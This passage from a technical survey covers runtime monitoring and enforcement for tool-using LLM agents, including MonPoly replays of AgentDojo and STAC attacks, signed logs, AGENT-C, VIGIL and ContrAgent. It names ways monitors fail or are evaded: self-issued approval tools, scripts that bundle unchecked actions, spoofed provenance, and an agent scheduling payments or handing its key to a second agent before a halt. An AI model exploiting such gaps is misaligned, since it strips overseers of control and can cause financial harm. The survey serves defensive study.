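All these methods assume that the system tries to record the events a rule mentions. Collections of recorded AI agent runs often don't meet this assumption. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran no agents themselves but replayed runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, the tool mentioned earlier for first-order temporal rules. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can divert an agent from its task. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a series of individually harmless tool calls that leads to a harmful step. R-Judge contains 571 records labelled as safe or unsafe.

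The monitor checked five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The rule for deletions is

G ∀x (delete(x) → O approve(x)).

| Records | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, benign runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
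| STAC, all attacks | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

With only 123 benign runs, the 95% interval for the second row is 22% to 38%. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, a monitor with AgentDojo's rates would raise about 41 false alarms for every real detection. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using the rules to select runs for people to review, not to block actions.

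The formulas worked as intended. MonPoly, its formally verified version, the separately developed tool DejaVu and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347 STAC attacks. The problem was that none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so O approve(x) is always false and each rule flags every action in its class. A list of forbidden tool names would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves payments, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

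In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. An early alarm does not necessarily give a chance to stop the attack, because the rules flag any action of a risky type and the alarm may concern a legitimate payment made before the attack.

R-Judge gives lower figures because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak. A rule about the order of actions cannot detect harm of this kind.

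A labelling error in the replay also caused silent passes. The program recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", short for "acknowledge". The tool name "invite_user_to_slack" also contains "ack", so the program counted inviting a colleague as an approval, which switched off the rules for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

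Even when a monitor correctly recognises an approval event, that event may be weak evidence that a person approved the action. In one STAC run, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something, and the monitor accepts the sequence. The agent itself makes the first call, and the tool's name does not show whether any person agreed.

### Why the approvals are missing

AgentDojo runs involve no approvals, so better record-keeping would not have captured any. Each run has exactly one user message, which sets the task. After that, nobody is present to approve the agent's proposed actions, and none of the 68 tools includes a request for approval.

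STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, so approvals are possible. A search for phrases that grant permission found them in 39 of the 483 runs, but only three of those runs had one before the harmful step, when it could have mattered.

For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline and retail requests. Its policy requires it to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. The runs average 7.08 user messages, and 52.5% contain explicit permission before a change. τ-bench has no approval tool either, so a monitor would have to recognise approvals in free text, which introduces labelling errors. The researchers could not measure detection on τ-bench because it contains no attacks. They suggest that future benchmarks combine its style of conversation with AgentDojo's attacks.

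### How much each field contributes

Kekatos and colleagues also measured what a monitor can do as the log becomes richer, using only the payment rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| What the log provides | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also a trustworthy source for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
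| Also approvals | No data | No data |
| Also times and system states | No data | No data |

Once the log identifies recipients, the rule can flag only payments to recipients who have not appeared in earlier account data. This nearly halves the number of benign runs flagged. GPT-4o has only 25 benign banking runs, so the researchers also combined 700 such runs from all the models in AgentDojo. The narrower rule cleared 75 benign runs that the general rule had flagged, and it added no new flags.

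This check relies on provenance, the record of where a value came from, which an attacker may be able to influence. In tests on banking and office tasks, untrusted text could mislead a simple provenance check in 94% to 99% of the runs that the check had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then made the monitor trust a value only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent had issued. This removed the failure they had tested, but it gives no protection if the lookup tool is compromised.

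The second and third rows of the table have identical figures because the stricter check makes no difference without an attacker. A team that tests its monitor only on ordinary logs would see no reason to prefer the stricter check.

The last two rows have no figures because none of the 1,545 banking runs contains an approval or a timestamp. None of the three benchmarks records the time of any event. To show that MonPoly can handle time limits, the researchers wrote their own logs. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepted an export with consent 12 hours old and flagged one with consent 48 hours old. These tests confirm that MonPoly evaluates the rule correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

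Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in an agent's log have twelve fields:

- the timestamp, the actor, the tool and the action
- the object, the recipient and the source
- identifiers for the approval and the session
- the system's state before and after the action
- the trust domain, which shows whether the information comes from a trusted part of the system

The refund rules show why the fields are necessary. A monitor needs the object and the approval identifier to tie an approval to one refund, and the timestamp to check a deadline in seconds. Existing benchmarks record the tool and the action, and some also record the object and recipient. The program that runs the agent has all twelve fields available during a tool call, so recording them takes little extra work.

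### Heartbeats and independent counts

Some assumptions about telemetry can themselves become formulas. A heartbeat is a signal that the program writing the log, the recorder, sends at regular intervals even if nothing has happened. If "beat" means that a heartbeat reaches the monitor, the formula

G F[0,60] beat

requires one within 60 seconds of every moment. The time limit matters because G F beat, without one, would never get a verdict. The monitor also needs a clock of its own, since it has to notice the absence of a message.

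It's tempting to combine the heartbeat with the rule it supports, as in

(G F[0,60] beat) → G ¬v,

The formula "if the telemetry works, the agent never commits a violation" makes a bad monitor. If the heartbeat stops for more than a minute, the condition is false, so the monitor reports "satisfied" just when it has lost contact with the system. It can also never report "violated", because even after an unapproved refund, a later interruption of the heartbeat would make the formula true. It is safer to monitor the two parts separately and treat the absence of violations as unconfirmed from the last heartbeat onwards. The "out of model" verdict of Cimatti and colleagues serves the same purpose.

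A heartbeat shows that the connection works, but not that every event arrived. If the heartbeat also includes the number of events sent so far, the monitor can detect losses. For example, if the count is twelve and the monitor has received eleven events, one is missing. Numbering the events also shows which one is missing.

None of this detects a payment that never reached the recorder. For that, the shop needs a record from somebody else, such as the payment provider's statement. Let bank(x) mean that payment x appears on the statement. The rule

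G ∀x (bank(x) → O pay(x))

then requires an earlier log entry for every payment. If the statement arrives once a day, the shop may discover a hidden refund a day late, but it will discover it as long as the money went through that provider.

### Signed logs and Proof of Execution

Heartbeats and counts deal with accidents, while the usual protection against deliberate changes to the log is to sign and link its entries. Each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of the previous entry, and the recorder signs each entry with a secret key. Editing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the link to the next one. Cutting off the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is still intact, so the monitor also uses the count in the heartbeat to check how long the chain should be.

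A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. If the agent reports that staff approved a refund when they didn't, and the recorder signs the report without checking it, the log contains a false entry with a valid signature.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to ensure that a signed log is also complete. Their system separates the component that proposes actions from those that authorise, perform and record them:

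1. The LLM proposes an action. The design doesn't trust it.
2. A gateway allows or refuses the action under a contract that lists what the agent may do, and signs the decision.
3. The effector, the only component with the credentials to change anything, sends an entry to the recorder.
4. The recorder signs the entry, links it to the previous one and returns an acknowledgement.
5. The effector performs the action.

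If only the effector holds the credentials and it always waits for the acknowledgement, every change within the system's boundary has a log entry. An engineer can then check the claim that every action produces an event by auditing access to the credentials. For the refund agent, only the effector would have the key to the payment service. The order of the steps also determines which error follows a crash. If the effector fails after step 4, the log contains a payment that never happened, which may cause a false alarm but not a silent pass.

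A validator then checks the finished log. Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the probability that an attacker gets it to accept a run that breaks one of the system's guarantees:

P ≤ (a negligible term for broken cryptography) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The trace completeness term, ε_tc, covers a change that has no log entry, for example because a credential leaked. The term ε_dep covers a step that used an undeclared input, so replaying the run may give a different result. The term ε_clock covers a recorder clock that runs backwards. Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three terms, which depend on how a company manages its credentials, software and clocks. If a company estimated each at 0.1%, the limit would be about 0.3%, and stronger cryptography would hardly reduce it.

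The formula has no term for a compromised gateway or recorder, or for clock error. The proof assumes that the gateway and the recorder are sound and that nobody has stolen their signing keys, so the limit no longer applies if somebody has. The condition on the clock is also weak, because a clock that always moves forwards can still be 15 seconds slow, as in the earlier example where a late halt appeared to be on time.

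The guarantees also cover only compliance with the contract. If the contract permits refunds of any size, the agent can issue excessive refunds and the system will still produce a valid, complete and tamper-evident record of them.

Rhodes and Kang, who work at AlphaBitCore, built a prototype that runs on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which is small compared with the time an LLM takes to reply. The validator rejected every manipulated trace in 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack, bypassing the gateway and altering the log. They point out that this result is guaranteed by the validator's design, so the test confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how well it resists an attacker who steals a key.

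Separating the components helps only if the agent cannot reach the log or the payment key. A shop should test this, for example by trying to access both with the agent's own credentials.

Logging will also be a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. An agent that only pays refunds would probably not count as high-risk. Article 12 also doesn't require signed entries or anything like the twelve fields, so a log can comply with the Act and still lack the approvals or timestamps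 needed to check a formula.

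## Stopping the system when a rule is broken

With a complete and trustworthy log, a monitor can report the $900 refund, but the report doesn't recover the money or prevent the next payment. To enforce a rule, a program has to act on the monitor's verdict, preferably before the agent's next tool call takes effect. How much the program can enforce depends on what it can do to the agent.

### What a monitor can enforce

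The simplest enforcing monitor observes the agent's actions and can only terminate the run. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), as *VIGIL* summarises it, established that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor must terminate the run at a particular step, based only on the steps so far. Terminating prevents every possible continuation, so it is justified only at a step from which every continuation would break the rule. The monitor can't stop a run that breaks the rule without ever reaching such a step.

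For G ¬v, the monitor can terminate the run when the agent proposes an unapproved $900 refund. Termination is never justified for the rule that a confirmation email eventually follows every refund, because the email could still come later.

The controller can enforce the halt rule, even though it is also a liveness property. Because the controller can cause the halt, it doesn't have to determine whether one will ever come. It can halt the agent within two steps of every violation, which enforces the bounded rule G(v → F≤2 h). Every trace that satisfies this bounded rule also satisfies the halt rule.

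Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2005) describes monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. A monitor for the refund agent could drop the $900 payment and let the conversation continue, or send a missing confirmation email itself. Insertion makes some liveness properties enforceable, but only if the monitor can perform the required action properly, as it can when the action is sending a standard email but not when it is resolving a complaint.

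ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, rejects tool calls but does not make missing calls on the agent's behalf. If a rule requires an eventual response, ContrAgent can only remind the agent before the session ends and record a failure if the response never comes. If the rule writer uses the stricter form G(trigger → X response), ContrAgent tells the agent which tool to call right after the trigger and rejects every other call. The agent can still end the session without calling that tool, because rejecting other calls can't force it to make the required one.

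### Covering every action and failing closed

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a trusted component that checks every relevant action and that nobody can bypass. Checking every such action is called complete mediation. Rhodes and Kang's design aims for complete mediation by giving only one component the credentials to change anything.

Even a gate on every tool call can miss an action inside a tool. In one test of *VIGIL*, the policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both without the check, so the monitor recorded only one call and missed the violation. The refund shop would have the same problem if the agent could run its own code on a machine that stores the payment key.

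An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. In ContrAgent's own evaluation, which replayed recorded attacks on agents, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call. Some of these only distracted the agent from its task, while others made it write something harmful in its reply.

The gate can crash or lose its connection. If the action is blocked when this happens, the gate fails closed, as Dobrin and Chmiel's safety kernel does. The refund agent's payment tool should require the gate's approval before paying, because a tool that pays unless the gate blocks it will keep paying when the gate is down.

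The controller in the earlier proof fails open, because the agent keeps running if the halt request never arrives. The shop could avoid this by giving the payment tool a permit that expires after 30 seconds and having the controller send a new one every 20 seconds. The controller halts the agent by no longer sending permits. A crashed controller or a cut cable also stops payments within 30 seconds, without any fairness assumption about the channel. But the design requires the two machines' clocks to agree, and an outage of little more than ten seconds could stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

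### The gap between the check and the payment

A gate can check every call correctly and still allow a wrong payment if something changes after the check. Suppose staff approve one $900 refund on order 17, and the customer has two chats open with two copies of the agent:

| Time | Chat A | Chat B | Unused approvals for order 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate finds an unused approval and allows the refund | – | 1 |
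| 2 | – | The gate finds an unused approval and allows the refund | 1 |
| 3 | The payment tool pays $900 | – | 0 |
| 4 | – | The payment tool pays $900 | 0 |

Both checks were correct when the gate made them, but the second payment breaks the rule that each approval covers only one payment.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, calls a system "split" if the decision and the action are separate steps. The gate evaluates the rule in one state, but other events may change that state before the action takes place. In an atomic system, the decision and the action are a single step, so nothing can happen between them. Fernandez proves that every split system has a trace in which it performs an action that is no longer permissible, while an atomic system has no such trace.

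The theorem assumes that outside events can make a permitted action impermissible, that they can happen at any time between the two steps, and that the gate can neither delay nor predict them. The proof is short. The problem disappears if nothing else can change the relevant data. The theorem is mainly useful for ruling out repairs that don't work. A more detailed policy doesn't help, because the gate applied the policy correctly to the state it checked. Checking again just before the payment leaves a shorter gap, but the data can still change during it.

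A lock or a database transaction that covers both steps closes the gap. The shop can't include an outside payment provider in its database transaction. But it can use one transaction to check that an approval is unused and mark it as used, then send the payment. Chat B would then find no unused approval. If the system crashed before sending the payment, staff would have to issue a new approval, which is a much smaller problem than paying twice.

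Fernandez classifies several common authorisation systems, including Amazon's AWS IAM and Open Policy Agent, as split. He rates only the Agent Control Protocol, which he presents in a companion paper, as fully atomic. He bases these ratings on the systems' designs, not on tests.

Referring a decision to a person lengthens the gap between checking the rule and making the payment. If the agent asks for approval of a payment on Friday and staff give it on Monday, the customer's bank may have returned the money over the weekend. Fernandez shows that the system has to check the rule again on Monday, in the same step as the payment.

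The same problem arises if the controller halts the agent after the gate allows a payment but before the payment tool pays. A halted agent has then paid a refund, which violates G ¬(h ∧ p). The payment tool therefore has to check for a halt in the same step in which it commits to the payment.

### What must be true of a halted agent

In the formulas, h is simply true or false. In a deployed system, somebody has to decide which observation makes it true, and a weak choice makes the halt rule easy to satisfy while payments continue:

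| h becomes true when | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| The controller sends a stop signal | Anything, if the signal gets lost |
| The agent's process ends | Scheduled jobs run, and other copies of the agent keep working |
| The payment service rejects the agent's credentials | Payments that the service accepted earlier go through |
| The service also has no accepted payments waiting | The agent acts through other services |

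Suppose the agent scheduled forty refunds for midnight before the halt. Ending its process does not cancel them. If it also started a second agent and gave it the payment key, that agent can keep making payments. Revoking the key stops both the refunds and the second agent, as long as the payment service checks the key again when each refund falls due. The evidence for h should therefore come from the payment service, not from the controller's record that it sent a signal.

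Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it come to a halt "in a safe state". The provision covers stopping by a person and does not require the system to halt automatically. It also does not define a safe state, which depends on the system.

For the refund agent, stopping all tool calls at once may not be safe. If the agent has marked an order as returned but has not yet paid the customer, a halt leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. One solution is to set two deadlines. If c means that no refund is half-finished and every open chat has a person to take it over, the rule could be

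G(v → (F≤2 h ∧ F≤20 c)).

The agent stops quickly, and staff or ordinary software then have more time to finish its work.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a similar division in which a gate blocks forbidden actions, a separate controller brings the system to a safe state, and a person has to authorise its recovery. Ahn has not implemented the proposal, so it lists necessary parts but provides no evidence that they work.

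### AGENT-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present AGENT-C, which checks tool calls before they run. Its rule language has predicates such as Before and After, which can also refer to data held by the tools. The check works as follows:

1. The LLM generates a tool name and arguments.
2. AGENT-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as how the customer originally paid.
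3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks the solver Z3 whether some continuation could still satisfy all the rules.
4. If Z3 answers yes, the call goes ahead. If Z3 answers no or runs out of time, AGENT-C discards the call, so it fails closed.
5. The LLM tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

With an open-weight model, AGENT-C can discard just the faulty part of the output and continue from there. Commercial providers do not give it enough access to token probabilities to do this, so it has to prompt their models again from the start. Both methods enforce the rules, but in a test with the small model Qwen3-8B, discarding just the faulty part completed more tasks than prompting again (42% against 37% on retail tasks) and used fewer tokens.

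In one test close to the running example, a customer who paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, which the shop's policy forbade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With AGENT-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The central theorem is that if the trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rules, it still can be after any call that AGENT-C allows. This prevents violations of Before rules, such as "authenticate the customer before showing an order". The guarantee is weaker for After rules, because the required call could always come later. If the LLM ends the conversation before making that call, AGENT-C records that the run ended in error but does not make the call itself.

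The theorem also depends on how well the rules are written. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". On its own, the formula would permit a refund to somebody else's gift card. For actions that need the customer's confirmation, the researchers gave the agent a tool called action_confirmed to record the approval. If the agent called this tool without asking the customer, the formula would still be satisfied. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, so the theorem does not cover the race between the two chats.

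They tested AGENT-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, plus 17 attack scenarios of their own for each setting. With AGENT-C, every model had 100% conformance and 0% harm. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and harm is the share of attacks that achieved their goal. The table gives the other results:

| Model and setting | Conformance without AGENT-C | Harm without AGENT-C | Task success without AGENT-C | Task success with AGENT-C |
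|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 5.9% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The theorem already implies full conformance with the ordering rules that AGENT-C enforces, so observing full conformance mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The harm figure is more informative because the researchers separately listed the malicious calls for each attack. But zero successes in only 34 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. Real attackers can also adapt to the gate.

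Task success rose in every row, but a task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. An unrestricted agent gets no credit for tasks it completed by breaking one, so the figures don't show how many customers AGENT-C turned away whom the unrestricted agent would have served. Enforcement also made the agent slower. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per ordinary task rose 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

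### VIGIL: checking a call against the whole run

*VIGIL* also uses Z3, but it uses an LLM to translate the documentation of "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools for agents, into rules. The solver checks each pending call against the trace so far. If a call is forbidden or lacks a required earlier step, the system blocks it and identifies the step at fault. If a later step could still meet an obligation, the system waits until the run ends to check it.

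The researchers tested this on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 violated a rule and 80 did not:

| Method | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to single actions | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which permits only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |

Given a rule and a complete list of events, the solver determines exactly whether the rule was broken. Mistakes come from translating the documentation into rules and from recording the events. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted bulk calendar changes, but the LLM left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged a change to a single event. The 96% catch rate probably overstates what the system would achieve in use, because the researchers kept a violating run only if its trace showed which steps were responsible.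 That removes many of the violations a monitor is most likely to miss.

The whole procedure averaged 4.38 seconds per run. The LLM's translation took 4.05 seconds of this, most of which a company could save by storing the translated rules. The solver took 0.27 seconds. There is no figure for task success, because the runs were recordings and the agents never had to respond to a block.

Another study covered 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. The system raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. In one case, NVIDIA's skills set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive hardware, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The study replaced external commands with programs that only logged them, so it identified calls the system would have blocked but did not test blocking in live use.

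### Contract-based supervision and liveness shielding

A contract in ContrAgent consists of an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For refunds, the contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantee that the agent stays within the authorised limit. If a check fails, the operator can see whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. ContrAgent checks its formulas by progression, so its reports of permanent violations are correct but can come late.

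Its developers tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 280 customer-service tasks, some of which the procedures permitted and some of which they prohibited:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second LLM judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

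The second LLM blocked as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent but also prevented most of the permitted ones. ContrAgent reduced completion of permitted tasks only in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, because the agent did not try again after receiving the message that a call was blocked. The benchmark supplies its procedures as structured rules, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with an ordinary company handbook. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the implementation was based on the company's software.

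A gate that refused every call would satisfy any rule that only forbids things. Liveness shielding therefore guides a system towards required goals as well as blocking unsafe actions. MPI-SWS's *Liveness Shielding of AI Systems* describes such mechanisms for learned policies, which are programs trained on data to choose an action in each situation. For the refund agent, the goal might be that every customer eventually gets an answer. A shield can guarantee this only if it has information about which actions lead to an answer and can make the agent take them. This is harder when the agent is an LLM conversing with a customer. The group's recent work on LLM agents is mainly about turning procedural manuals into validated checks and models. The project page gives no measurements.

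### When an automatic halt is worth its cost

Halting an agent automatically is faster than waiting for a person to respond. An agent that makes one tool call per second makes 600 in the ten minutes it may take somebody to read an alert. But many alerts may be false. If a shop halted its agent at every alert from a monitor like VIGIL, and the false alarm rate was the same as in the test on recorded runs, it would interrupt one harmless run in ten.

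A simple calculation shows when a response is worthwhile. Let q be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the harm that the response prevents if it is, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. The response pays on average if

q·H > (1 − q)·C, or equivalently q > C/(C + H).

Suppose a needless halt costs the shop $200 in delays, and a justified one prevents $3,000 in further refunds. Halting then saves money on average if more than 6.25% of alerts are genuine. Blocking a single refund might cost $5 in staff time if the alert is false and save $900 if it is genuine, so blocking saves money on average if more than about 0.55% of alerts are genuine. With the error-prone labeller from the earlier example, about 1% of alerts were genuine, so the shop should block individual refunds but not halt the agent. With a fixed rule that compares amounts and approvals, nearly every alert should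 be genuine, so halting would be worthwhile too.

The two responses also suit different events. If the gate blocks an unapproved refund, it has worked, and the agent can ask for approval and continue. The halt rule applies only if an unapproved refund has gone through, which means the gate has failed or the agent has found a way round it. The shop then has little reason to trust the gate with the next payment, so it should halt the agent until somebody finds the cause.

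Stopping a system can itself do serious harm. If an agent passes critical alarms to nurses in a hospital, stopping it may leave patients without help, so C could exceed H even when the alert is genuine. A system like this needs a backup that takes over at once, such as a simple program that forwards every alarm, and the rule should require the handover as well as the halt. The refund shop also needs a way to serve customers without its agent, in case someone provokes false alerts to stop the agent.
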